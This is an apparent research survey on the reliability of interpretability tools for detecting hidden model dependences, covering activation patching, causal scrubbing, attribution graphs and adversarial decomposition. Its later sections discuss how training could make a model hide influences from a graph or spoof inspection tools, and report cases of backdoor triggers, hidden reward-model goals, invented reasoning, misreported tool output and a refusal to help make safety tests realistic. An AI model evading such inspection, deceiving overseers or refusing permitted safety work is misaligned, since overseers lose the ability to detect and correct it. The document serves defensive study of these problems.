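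This layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of the direction reduced the effect of patching from 46.7% to 13.5%, although that part had no effect by itself. A direction that DAS found in the residual stream passed a similar test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model now favours the wrong name on average.

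Makelov and colleagues describe a small linear network in which the distinction between real and illusory directions depends on the choice of coordinates. The network copies its input $x$. Its hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. If $x = 1$ and we patch in the value from $x = 5$ along the diagonal of the first two coordinates, the hidden layer becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes 5, as if we had patched the third number. Rotating the coordinates turns the diagonal into the direction that carries the signal. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

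The MLP might also really contain two directions that carry the signal and always cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. Their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts contains such a direction, so all those layers would need a cancelling pair.

A search like DAS is especially prone to this error because it selects directions for their effect on the output. Transcoder features are less prone to it because they are trained to reconstruct the MLP's output. But an analyst who wants to show that test results drive approvals could search for a direction that flips the approvals, and might find one in a layer that plays no part in the decision.

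### Activations the model never produces

The dormant coordinate is an extreme example of a common problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often push activations outside the range the model produces on its own. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They found this problem with three common methods, and they note that Lindsey and colleagues multiply some features by up to 15 in their experiments.

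Often this is harmless. Later layers may not read the direction in which the activation has moved, or they may use only the sign of a number, so that an unusual size makes no difference. It becomes harmful when the unusual activation switches on a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the model that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. Grant and colleagues give an example with three neurons that read four numbers:

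$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4) \end{aligned}$$

The network answers A if the three neurons add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. The natural activations for A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and those for B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The third neuron is 0 on all four, so the network recognises A through the first two neurons alone.

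A common way to test for a "difference between A and B" is to subtract the average B activation from the average A activation and add the result to the activation in a B case. Here the difference is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which sets the first two neurons to 0 and the third to 0.5. The answer changes to A, as the researcher predicted, but through the one neuron that never contributes to A naturally. The same intervention can also appear to work in one context and produce an unexpected third answer in another, so a few successful trials don't rule out this problem.

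As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues change how DAS chooses its interventions. For each one, they average natural activations that have the values the intervention is supposed to set, and penalise the distance between this average and the altered activation:

$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\, L_{\text{CL}}$$

With a small $\epsilon$, this moved the altered activations of a Llama model closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. On artificial data, a version of the penalty also helped the interventions generalize to classes left out of the search. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart.

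Staying close to natural activations also limits what the engineer can test. An activation that combines an unfamiliar account with passing tests may be unusual, but the engineer needs that combination to find out whether the model relies on the account or the tests. Submitting the same code change from an unfamiliar account avoids the problem, because the model then computes the activations itself.

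### Effects that cancel

An ablation can also leave the output unchanged because the effects it removes cancel out. Suppose passing tests add 1 to the code reviewer's margin, the familiar account adds 3, and a risky edit subtracts 3, leaving a margin of 1. If the analyst's circuit contains only the passing tests, switching off everything else removes +3 and −3 together, so the margin and the decision stay the same. But switching off the account alone would lower the margin to −2, and the model would reject the change.

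Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, is meant to be a stricter test than plain ablation. An analyst first states what information each part of the model carries, then replaces each part's activation with its value on another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is true. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their values from any input. If the analyst claims that the code reviewer's decision depends only on the test results, the analyst can swap in activations from any other change with the same results, whoever submitted it. If the claim is true, the model should perform as well as before.

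False claims can pass this test too. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applies it to small programs whose workings are known. In one example, the right answer is the XOR of two bits, but the program always returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. To test the false claim that it returns the second bit, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit fixed and randomises the first. The program is still wrong half the time, so the claim passes.

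In the other example, a program should add up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too much. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false claim is that the program ignores it. Swapping in the last number from another list changes nothing in half the cases, where the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases the error falls to 0, and in another quarter it rises to 4. The average is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$$

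which matches the original program exactly. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends checking the error on each input separately, since the effects cancel only in the average.

Readers of that post disagreed about whether an explanation should have to match every individual output. One argument against this requirement is that models contain random interference, and an explanation that omits it may still correctly predict how well the model will do on new data. The argument for it is that something harmless on average on one set of inputs, such as a leftover memorised response, could do damage on another.

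The second argument is stronger for anyone checking a single approval. Suppose favouring familiar accounts makes the code reviewer approve ten changes it would otherwise have rejected, five bad and five good. Randomising the account leaves the reviewer's accuracy unchanged, so a test based on average accuracy would show no effect from the account, even though the account decided all ten cases.

Checking each input doesn't help if the explanation is too vague to be wrong. If an analyst claims only that some part of a model sorts a list, any sorting procedure fits the claim, including one that fails on untested inputs. The post therefore warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

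### Backup parts

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant if another part takes over. Suppose the familiar account adds 2 to the margin through one attention head and everything else contributes −1, for a margin of 1. When the engineer switches that head off, a later, previously inactive head adds 1.8. The margin falls only to 0.8, the model still approves, and the engineer concludes that the first head hardly matters. Switching off both heads would bring the margin to −1.

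In 2023 work cited by Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one component of a large language model, later components that were normally dormant became active. Patching a whole component could therefore understate its importance.

Backup differs from the redundancy in the previous section, where several parts do the same work in the normal run and an attribution graph of that run could show them all. A backup part contributes nothing until somebody intervenes, so the graph would correctly omit it or show its contribution as near zero.

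The engineer could prevent the takeover by holding all later parts at their original values while switching off the first head. The margin would then drop by the full 2. But this also blocks any normal effect the first head has through those later parts, so the engineer needs to run the experiment both with and without holding them fixed. If the results are very different, either backup or an indirect effect could be responsible, and the engineer has to examine the later parts to find out which.

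### The choice of measurement

A circuit's score depends on how researchers measure it, even when the model has no dormant pathways or backup. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, what values they substituted, and whether they ablated at every position in the text.

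Miller and colleagues retested the best-known circuit, which names the right person in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's margin in favour of the right name. Ablating connections instead of whole parts gave substantially higher scores, and replacing the ablated values with values from other prompts instead of averages gave lower ones. The combination that best matched its discoverers' description gave a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

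The score also depended on whether the margins were averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has a margin of 2 on both. Averaging the margins first gives a score of $2/2.5 = 80\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The circuit matches neither prompt well, but either summary could make it look reasonable. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between prompts in the real circuit too, with a few extreme scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

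Some of these choices change what counts as the right circuit. One tiny transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing and makes the connection seem unnecessary. Setting the value to zero removes the position information and breaks the calculation. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only once researchers have also chosen an ablation.

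Suppose the engineer auditing the code reviewer replaces activations with values from other code changes that also came from familiar accounts. The replacements then contain the same information about the account as the originals. The ablation removes everything that varies between the changes but keeps the account's influence, which is what the engineer is looking for, so a circuit that omits this influence can appear complete.

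Researchers also take a shortcut that introduces further errors. Activation patching needs a separate run for every part they want to test, so large studies often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. If patching changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, and $M$ is the margin or another output score, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

This assumes that the output responds in a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, break the error into a main term that depends on curvature, written with the matrix of second derivatives $H$, and a remainder:

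$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

For example, suppose changing one activation by $\delta$ raises the margin by $0.1\delta + 0.5\delta^2$. If $\delta = 2$, attribution patching gives 0.2, but the true effect is $0.2 + 2 = 2.2$. An analyst who discarded every activation with an estimated effect below 0.5 would discard this one.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that curvature in the patched part itself barely predicted the error. They correct the estimate by calculating the curvature term. For large changes, they divide $\delta$ into smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

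| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming a person | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming a person | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, naming a person | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In two of these cases, five correction steps removed over 80% of the error. The correction hardly helped for factual recall in Gemma, and on Pythia a single step more than doubled the error because $\delta$ was too large for the approximation.

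Such an error can leave an important attention head out of a circuit. One head in GPT-2 that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the 20 highest-ranked heads would have omitted it. Zhang and Wang propose a warning score that compares the size of the curvature term with the estimate itself. This head scored 1.32, above their threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. But on Pythia, only 36% of the estimates above that threshold were off by more than half, so a high score is a reason to run the full experiment, not proof of an error.

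Each edge in an attribution graph is exact within the frozen copy of the model, so this problem doesn't affect individual edges. But features have thresholds, so predicting an ablation's effect by following edges through several features is again an approximation.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

The most detailed case of these problems in readable circuits began with an attempt to make models easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which a person can trace by hand.

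For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that did the task well. The search learns which nodes (single neurons or channels) to keep, and fixes all others at their average activation. It minimises a combination of task error and the number of nodes kept. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

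Gao and colleagues tested whether circuits were both necessary and sufficient. Performance survived when they ablated everything outside a circuit and dropped sharply when they ablated the circuit itself. They also used one circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. The circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the ablations, because the search hadn't selected the circuit for its behaviour on long lists. But Gao and colleagues write that average-value ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

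In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether the circuits described what the models did.

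One check used a task that no model had any reason to learn. The real task was to complete sentences such as "when mia was at the park, she" with the right pronoun. In the nonsense version, the next word had to be "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of these right. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but the nonsense circuit can't describe how the model does the task, because the search built the behaviour by choosing what to delete. Drori had reason to suspect this, because earlier work had found that similar searches got good results on vision tasks even from networks with random weights.

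Another check compared activations in the circuit with those in the full model. For the pronoun task, the full model uses an attention head that attends from the last word to the name. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. It still retrieves the name because the search kept only channels that respond strongly to names and barely to anything else. So the circuit gives the right pronoun but omits a crucial step in how the model finds it.

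Some nodes also had different functions before and after pruning. In a circuit that decided whether a sentence ends in a question mark, one node distinguished questions from statements and shifted the output accordingly. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node activated negatively on women's names in the circuit but positively on men's names in the full model. Someone who labelled these nodes from the circuit alone would therefore misdescribe what they do in the full model.

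The most relevant result for an audit comes from 100 runs of the search on a simplified version of the two-name task. The prompts looked like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the pronoun had to match the first name. Every prompt in the search had one male name and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the first name's gender, which is the intended rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

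Of the 100 runs, 77 found circuits that did well enough on the mixed-gender prompts. Drori then tested those circuits on same-gender prompts, where the full model is right 81% of the time, versus 89% on mixed-gender ones. Many of the circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero because they used the wrong rule. The second name may have some influence on the full model, since its accuracy drops slightly, but a model that used only the wrong rule would fail almost every same-gender prompt.

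The runs differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, yet they produced circuits with opposite behaviour on new prompts. Likewise, if passing tests and the account always occur together in the analyst's prompts, a search for the code reviewer's circuit could find one that tracks passing tests instead of the account.

### How the circuits succeed, and what might fix them

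The model's final normalisation step partly explains this. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so when pruning shrinks the stream, the step magnifies whatever remains. For example, the full model might write 2 units towards the right answer in a stream of length 20, while the circuit keeps only 0.4 units in a stream of length 2. After dividing by length, the full model has 0.1 and the circuit has 0.2, so the circuit favours the right answer more strongly even though it kept only a fifth of the signal.

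Drori tried using the full model's scaling factors in the circuit, which prevents this, but the circuits found by the search then had to be much larger to perform as well. The new circuits did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller one. Drori didn't expect this and suggests that the search settings may have suited one model better by chance. Because every run for a given model used the same settings, the 100 runs may also be less independent than they appear.

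A reader who works on splitting model weights into components pointed out that a search free to delete many nodes can choose deletions whose effects cancel in a way that produces the desired answer. With enough nodes to choose from, a small circuit can be made to produce almost any result. The reader suggested letting an adversary decide which of the deleted nodes to switch back on, which would also remove the need to fix the scaling factors.

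Drori stresses that these results count against the search method, not against training sparse models. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used average values. Someone who seems to be on Gao's team replied that average values usually gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Drori now thinks average values might have produced more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The nonsense task and the same-gender failures therefore don't establish that the circuits Gao and colleagues published are wrong, and the team's successful prediction about long lists is a reason to think that at least one of those circuits captures something real.

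It is also hard to say what a better score would measure. Drori checked how many of the full model's 20 most important nodes were in the circuit, ranked by how much ablating each one hurt performance. Every circuit he examined did badly. But many of the missing nodes were active nearly everywhere and had no clear meaning, so they may only keep activations in their normal range, and omitting them may matter little.

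Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because their pruning doesn't directly optimise for task performance. He hadn't tested this, and would most like someone to look for graphs that lead to clearly wrong predictions about new prompts. His argument is reasonable, because keeping the most influential nodes gives a procedure much less freedom to assemble a new mechanism than searching for deletions that produce the right answer. But it covers only the pruning step, and any errors in the transcoder also affect the graph.

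## Whether a model would come to have a misleading circuit

The false features, skipped steps and unfaithful circuits in the earlier examples came from the tools, the analysts' choices or the ordinary way networks compute. Nobody had trained those models to fool an analyst. Tool error is therefore the best-documented cause of misleading circuits. There is much less evidence that training could favour them, and less still that a model could produce one deliberately.

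Tool error also affects behaviour that matters for safety. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a disguised request that made it spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of four words and start explaining how to make one. After one sentence, the model wrote "However" and refused to continue. The graph attributes this word partly to features that respond to the start of a new sentence. When the researchers switched those features off with attention patterns frozen, the model mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, the model carried on with the instructions. Someone who ran only the frozen version would have concluded that the features affect how the model words its refusal, and missed that they affect whether it refuses at all.

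### How training could favour a misleading circuit

The developers in the earlier example penalise the code reviewer whenever its graph shows the account name driving an approval. A small calculation shows when this penalty would hide the reviewer's dependence on the name instead of removing it.

Let $v$ be the account's visible contribution to the margin and $h$ its hidden contribution, for example through attention patterns. Suppose also that familiar accounts usually submit good code in the training data, so that a total contribution of 2 gives the most accurate decisions. Training then minimises something like

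$$L = (v + h - 2)^2 + \lambda v + \mu h \qquad (v, h \ge 0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\mu$ reflects how much harder the hidden route is for the model to use. Take $\mu = 1$. With no penalty, the minimum is at $v = 2$ and $h = 0$, so the graph shows the whole dependence. With $\lambda = 3$, the minimum moves to $v = 0$ and $h = 1.5$. The graph now gives the account no role, although the account keeps three-quarters of its influence. A stronger penalty changes nothing, because $v$ is already zero. The dependence disappears completely only if $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both at least 4, and the developers control only $\lambda$.

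This equation shows what the penalty rewards, but it doesn't predict what will happen, because real training adjusts billions of weights and may never find the hidden route. The equation also suggests a better remedy, which is for the developers to balance the data so that the account no longer predicts good code. The 2 in the first term then becomes 0, and the model gains nothing from either route.

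Developers can create similar pressure without training on the graph, by using it to decide which version to release. Suppose the data make every version of the code reviewer depend on the account, and the graph fails to show this in one version out of five. A developer who checks one version has an 80% chance of finding the problem. But if the developer keeps retraining with new random starting values until a version passes, it will take five attempts on average, and the graph of the passing version won't show the dependence. So the value of the check depends on what the developer does after a failure.

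Two related findings support this argument by showing that optimisation can change an inspection tool's results without removing the behaviour being inspected. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, altered the circuits found in image classifiers while training the models to keep their original outputs. Researchers have also trained language models to evade monitors that read their activations. Neither finding involves attribution graphs of a language model, which may be harder to evade than a single monitor because an analyst can follow up with interventions.

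### Hidden causes that researchers knew or found

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some of the training text described these biases, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it didn't reveal the goal when asked.

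That penalty applied to the model's words, and the goal remained easy to find inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features and found one for the biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, but in only one when the same text lacked the dialogue format. The model also tended to add an unrequested rhyme about the poem it had just written. In one case, suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the added rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

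The result was less clear when the model was asked for the best soup ingredient and answered "Chocolate". The path through the bias features was weak, and stronger paths led to "Chocolate" from features for herbs and other ordinary cooking. An analyst who kept only the strongest paths would have seen a strange but harmless association. But when the researchers steered the bias features negatively, the answer changed to "vegetables". A fairly small improper influence seems to have decided the outcome, as the familiar account did in the code reviewer. The experiment may exaggerate this, because negative steering does more than remove a feature's contribution. The researchers also knew which goal to look for, and an auditor usually wouldn't.

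In another case, the graph showed that the model's written reasoning gave a false account of how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a calculation involving cos(23423), which it can't compute unaided, and the user suggested an answer. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate value that would lead there. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written reasoning changed to match. The graph didn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

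Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, tested whether an existing CLT could find a behaviour that later training had added. They used reinforcement learning to make Google's Gemma 3 1B exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible but invented reasoning. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hints. They then applied public CLTs that others had trained on the original Gemma. They inferred that training had added new computation wherever the CLTs failed to reconstruct the new model's activations.

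They found such changes mainly in layers 20 to 23, along with two features that were active on every tested prompt but never in the original model. However, the CLTs couldn't distinguish reading the hint from harmless changes in answer format. The signal specific to hints was only about a tenth the size of the total change.

This also weakens one of their conclusions. The pattern of reconstruction failures was very similar for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971, and Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever they suggest. The format changes alone could produce a correlation that high. If the shared format pattern has ten times the spread of the hint-specific signal, and that signal is completely unrelated in the two conditions, the correlation is still

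$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

Simply removing the hints reveals the dependence much more clearly, since accuracy falls by 60 percentage points.

A model's activations can also look normal to a probe when something unusual has already determined the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its initial training. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French. Probes trained on the activations to distinguish the two languages recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the same probes classified the activations as English through much of the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French.

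The researchers traced the trigger with activation patching instead. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger words at the last position of the prompt, with no head responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the last layer's MLP, which turns it into French and accounts for about 63% of the effect. Replacing the activation at the last position with one from a run with common English words in place of the trigger removed about 95% of the effect at each of the three layers tested.

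Kulumba and colleagues propose that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. They acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the probes fail, so the patching results are the stronger evidence. The patching experiments depended on knowing the trigger, which let the researchers construct a matching prompt without it. An engineer who doesn't suspect the account has no such pair of runs to compare. The researchers didn't use attribution graphs, so we don't know whether one would have revealed the trigger.

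### Circuit evidence in a system card

Developers already use attribution graphs to judge whether a model's suspicious behaviour is deceptive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its pre-release tests, reports a case in which a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model had misreported the result on purpose.

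The graph suggested "a more benign explanation". The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. When it wrote its reply, one mechanism read the tool's result and promoted 492, while a stronger one read the earlier calculation and promoted 491. But the researchers also report that further features for deception became active after the model had written 491. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic concludes that the number came from the earlier calculation and that the model then recognised its claim as misleading.

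The graph is reasonable evidence of where 491 came from, but weaker evidence of intent. A model that meant to misreport the tool's result would probably also take 491 from its own calculation, so the graph would look much the same under either explanation. Anthropic's account of the case mentions no experiment that suppressed either mechanism.

In training, Opus 4.6 was rewarded for answering 48 to a geometry problem because somebody had mislabelled the correct answer, 24. In one transcript, the model repeatedly worked out 24 but kept writing 48. Another graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The labelling error is independent evidence for this explanation and makes it much more credible.

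Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic and claimed that doing so would undermine them. This made little sense, so Anthropic's researchers suspected a cover story. They found no features for concealment or false excuses at that point in the reply, except ones the request had already activated, and Anthropic also draws some reassurance from this. But the SAE they used covered only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it could have missed concealment computed in other layers.

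Lindsey and colleagues had already warned against relying on such negative results. They considered it very likely that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation, and wrote that finding no problem should change one's mind only a little. For example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the code reviewer relies on the account, and the graph would miss this 70% of the time but never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

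$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7.2\%$$

If the model could reliably spoof the graph, a clean result would leave the probability at 10%.

### What a model would need to spoof a graph on purpose

None of these studies documents a language model spoofing an attribution graph. To spoof one deliberately, a model would need to know how the tool works, control its own computation, and have enough capacity outside the tool's coverage.

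A model can easily learn how the tools work in general, because researchers publish their methods. The training data for Opus 4.6 included web text up to May 2025, two months after *Circuit Tracing* appeared. There are also signs that the model connects prompts with published safety research. Anthropic gave it a prompt in the format of an experiment that the company had published in December 2024. The activation oracle's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that month, though the model's answer showed no sign of recognising the experiment. But a model couldn't learn which features a particular dictionary contains just from knowing how researchers build attribution graphs.

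It looks much harder for a model to control its own computation. A model can't rewrite its weights while it answers a question, although the text it writes does affect its later activations. It may also have little insight into how it works. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92, separately works out that it ends in 5, and combines the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a different process.

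A model that can't describe how it adds probably can't rearrange the process to suit an inspector, although people can control movements they can't describe. In the geometry problem, Opus 4.6 wrote in capitals that the answer was 24 and still ended with 48, which also suggests limited control. Both examples are weak evidence about later models, because the addition example comes from Haiku 3.5, a 2024 model, and the geometry transcript came from training with a faulty reward.

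Capacity is probably the easiest requirement to meet. Whether an account is familiar is a single yes-or-no fact, and the CLT for Haiku had a reconstruction error of more than 20%, which leaves room for it. A computation spread over many weak parts could use even more of the model without standing out. In Gaperon, the trigger signal passed through many layers without the language probes detecting it.

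A model would also need a reason to mislead an inspector. In a risk report on one of its models, Anthropic mentions "active obfuscation in rare cases" by previous versions. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a model might be inclined to hide things, but it is evidence about behaviour, not circuits. If a misleading circuit isn't a tool error, training pressure currently seems a more likely cause than deliberate deception, because it requires neither knowledge of the tool nor deliberate control.

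### Whether the analyst can stay ahead

The best reply to both worries is that the analyst can choose tools after training, when the model's weights no longer change. The analyst can train a dictionary of features that didn't exist while the model was learning and, if it finds nothing, train another with different starting values or a different design. The instability that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in transcoders helps here. Two of their transcoders for the same model shared only about 2% of their features, so neither the model nor its training could have adapted to the particular features an analyst would end up with. If each tool has a 30% chance of missing a hidden dependence, and the tools fail independently, the chance that three tools all miss it is only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$.

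This advantage shrinks when the tool is older than the finished model. The CLTs that Singhal and Kumar used are public, so anyone who fine-tunes Gemma 3 can check how each change affects the resulting graphs and keep training until they look harmless. An auditor who then uses the same CLTs is relying on a tool that the model has already been trained against. Even if nobody has done this, the CLTs were made for the original model and may poorly represent computation learned during fine-tuning.

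Developers also reuse a tool while training a single model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot from partway through the later stages of training and applied it to other snapshots, after confirming that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. This check is sensible for general quality, but it wouldn't detect a rare change. If the error doubled on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.01%.

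Anthropic also used the SAE to monitor some training transcripts for features related to deception and other concerns. It says this was to find worrying behaviour, and doesn't report rewarding the model for its feature readings. Still, if developers adjusted the training each time the monitoring flagged a problem, until it flagged none, they could end up selecting a version that no longer triggers that particular SAE, much like the developer who retrains until the graph passes.

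Training a fresh dictionary on the final weights would avoid this problem, but not blind spots that every dictionary shares. If all three of the analyst's tools keep attention patterns fixed, they will all miss any dependence that works through those patterns. The chance of missing a dependence then stays at 30%, however many dictionaries the analyst trains.

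## Tests that search for the worst case

Suppose an explanation of the code reviewer gives the right reason for all but one code change in 10,000. If the engineer tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen changes, the chance of finding no mistake is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. Passing this test gives little assurance if the mistakes are concentrated in the approvals that an engineer would want to stop, a danger described in the first section.

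A single ablation is no safer, because the effects it removes can cancel out, as the effects of the familiar account and the risky edit did in an earlier example. If an explanation leaves out two parts, the engineer could try all four combinations of ablations, but if it leaves out 40, there are about a trillion combinations.

Researchers can use an adversary, a procedure that searches for the test on which an explanation does worst, or they can prove a limit on how badly it can do on any test in some range. The concern behind both approaches is a few years old. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) among the evidence that methods for finding circuits lack robustness. The newer methods differ mainly in whether they vary the ablation, the prompt, or the examples used to find the circuit.

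### An adversary that chooses the ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, whose strict definition of mechanistic faithfulness appeared in the first section, published a method in May 2026 that trains explanations against an adversary. They call it adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It trains no substitute for the model's layers, and instead splits each of the model's own weight matrices $W$ into simple pieces:

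$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each product $U_c V_c^\top$ is a rank-one subcomponent. It takes the dot product of its input with $V_c$ and multiplies $U_c by the result. With $V_c = (1, 0)$ and $U_c = (0, 2)$, for example, the input $(3, 5)$ gives a dot product of 3 and an output of $(0, 6)$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets VPD separate features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ always add up to exactly the original matrix.

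For each token, a second network rates the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent, from 0 if the model doesn't need it there to 1 if it does. The adversary then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$, which can take any value from $g_c$ to 1:

$$W'(m) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between. Within these limits, the adversary uses gradient ascent to find the masks that change the model's output the most:

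$$\max_m\; D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W'(m))\big)$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same.

In the example where the account and the risky edit cancel each other out, suppose the second network rates only the passing tests as important. The adversary can then switch off the account but leave the edit on, which flips the decision to "reject". To prevent this, training has to raise the importance of both the account and the edit, even though removing them together doesn't change the decision.

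The adversary can also switch off $\Delta$, which by definition has an importance of 0. If the account's influence were in $\Delta$, removing $\Delta$ would expose it. In attribution graphs built with transcoders, by contrast, the error nodes always stay in place and keep supporting the output.

The full training loss used by Bushnaq and colleagues has five terms. The first two measure the damage done by the adversary and by randomly chosen masks. The third penalises importance, summing $g_c^p$ over all subcomponents for some $p > 0$, to keep explanations short. The fourth penalises how often each subcomponent is important, to discourage merging unrelated functions into one subcomponent. The fifth keeps $\Delta$ small.

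### The decomposed model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

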